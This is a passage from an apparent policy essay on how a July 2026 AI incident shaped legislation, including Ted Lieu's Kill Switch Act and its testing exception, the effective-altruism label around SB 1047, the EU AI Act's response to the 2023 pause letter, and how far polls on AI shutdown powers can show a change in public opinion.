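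Klonick also doesn't mention the FRONTIER Act, which was six days old when she published and already contained much of what she wanted, including audits and coverage of internal use. The framing she criticised had not kept other proposals out of Congress. Lieu himself planned to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, while still pressing for the Kill Switch Act, according to Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

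Her fourth step is untested, because neither bill had become law by late November. If the Kill Switch Act passed, some parts would be easier to correct than others. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, so officials could in principle extend the law to unreleased models. But the bill doesn't require them to update the definition of an incident, which contains the exception for testing. Removing that exception would probably require another act of Congress, the kind of obstacle Klonick had in mind.

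Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Lieu then reintroduces the Kill Switch Act with the same exception, that will be better evidence than the July text that the mistake has lasted, because he will have had four months to read the August reports.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more broadly that rival stories about AI narrow the range of policies people consider. In their account, people who fear extinction favour central control, while accelerationists reject regulation and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. They argue that these stories could affect policy but did not measure an effect. The coalition behind Public Citizen's letter doesn't fit the pattern well. It included the Future of Life Institute, the voting-rights group Common Cause and several climate groups. Moshe Vardi, a reluctant signer of the 2023 pause letter, also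 signed this one. The signers had different fears about AI but could agree on an investigation and binding rules.

### The effective-altruism label after 2023

The claim that effective altruists had staged a coup at OpenAI also added to an existing political argument about their influence in Washington. In October 2023, five weeks before the board fired Altman, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was paying for AI staff in congressional offices. The firing gave critics of that network a more dramatic story.

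The label came up again in the fight over SB 1047, when some opponents called the bill an effective-altruist project. They had some evidence, since one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Their claim did not depend on what had happened at OpenAI, so the later testimony about the firing would not have refuted it. The source of the money is also weak evidence about whether the bill would have worked.

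Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He did not mention effective altruism. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The effective altruism label had lasted as a term of abuse, but nothing in these official decisions suggests that it determined the result. It could still have influenced legislators in private, which a veto message would not record.

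### The pause letter in legislation

The 2023 pause letter had a more visible effect in Europe. That April, a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act replied publicly. They disagreed with some of the letter's statements but shared the signatories' concern about very powerful AI, and they promised to write rules for such systems. The final Act does not require a pause, but it does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

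The letter probably strengthened a proposal for these rules that was already under discussion. European governments had added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, before the letter existed, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for such a change. The letter's best-known request failed, but its lesser-known ideas about evaluation and oversight made progress.

In the United States, talk of slowing AI down returned after the July intrusion. The opinion piece on Lieu's website cites the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and describes the pending bills as sharing the idea that AI companies "need to slow down their race". The employees had not asked for an immediate slowdown, and neither July bill sets a general limit on the speed of AI development, though both could restrict a particular model in an emergency.

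### Polls and public beliefs

None of these documents shows what the public came to believe. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The press release calls the poll recent but doesn't give its date or the wording of the question. The figure could show an effect of the intrusion only if the interviews took place on or after 21 July and there were an earlier figure to compare it with.

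There seems to be no published poll that asked the same question before and after OpenAI's admission. Even if there were, support this high would leave little room for an increase. With 1,000 people in each of two simple random samples, the margin of error for a change from 86% would be about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. Pollsters could therefore miss a small change, and the largest possible increase would be 14 points. Most people will also agree to an off switch if nobody mentions a cost. A question that made them choose between shutdown powers and audits would reveal more about which reading of the incident they accepted.

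Asking the same people what they thought had happened would help even more. A pollster could ask whether OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails, once in late July and again after the August reports. People who learned the answer but kept their explanation would show that a framing had outlasted a correction. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effect of short political statements about AI had disappeared after two months. If the effect of the intrusion news on the general public faded as quickly, most of it would have gone by the time the companies signed the accord in late September. Legislators and campaigners are less likely to forget, since many were working on the subject before July and have continued.
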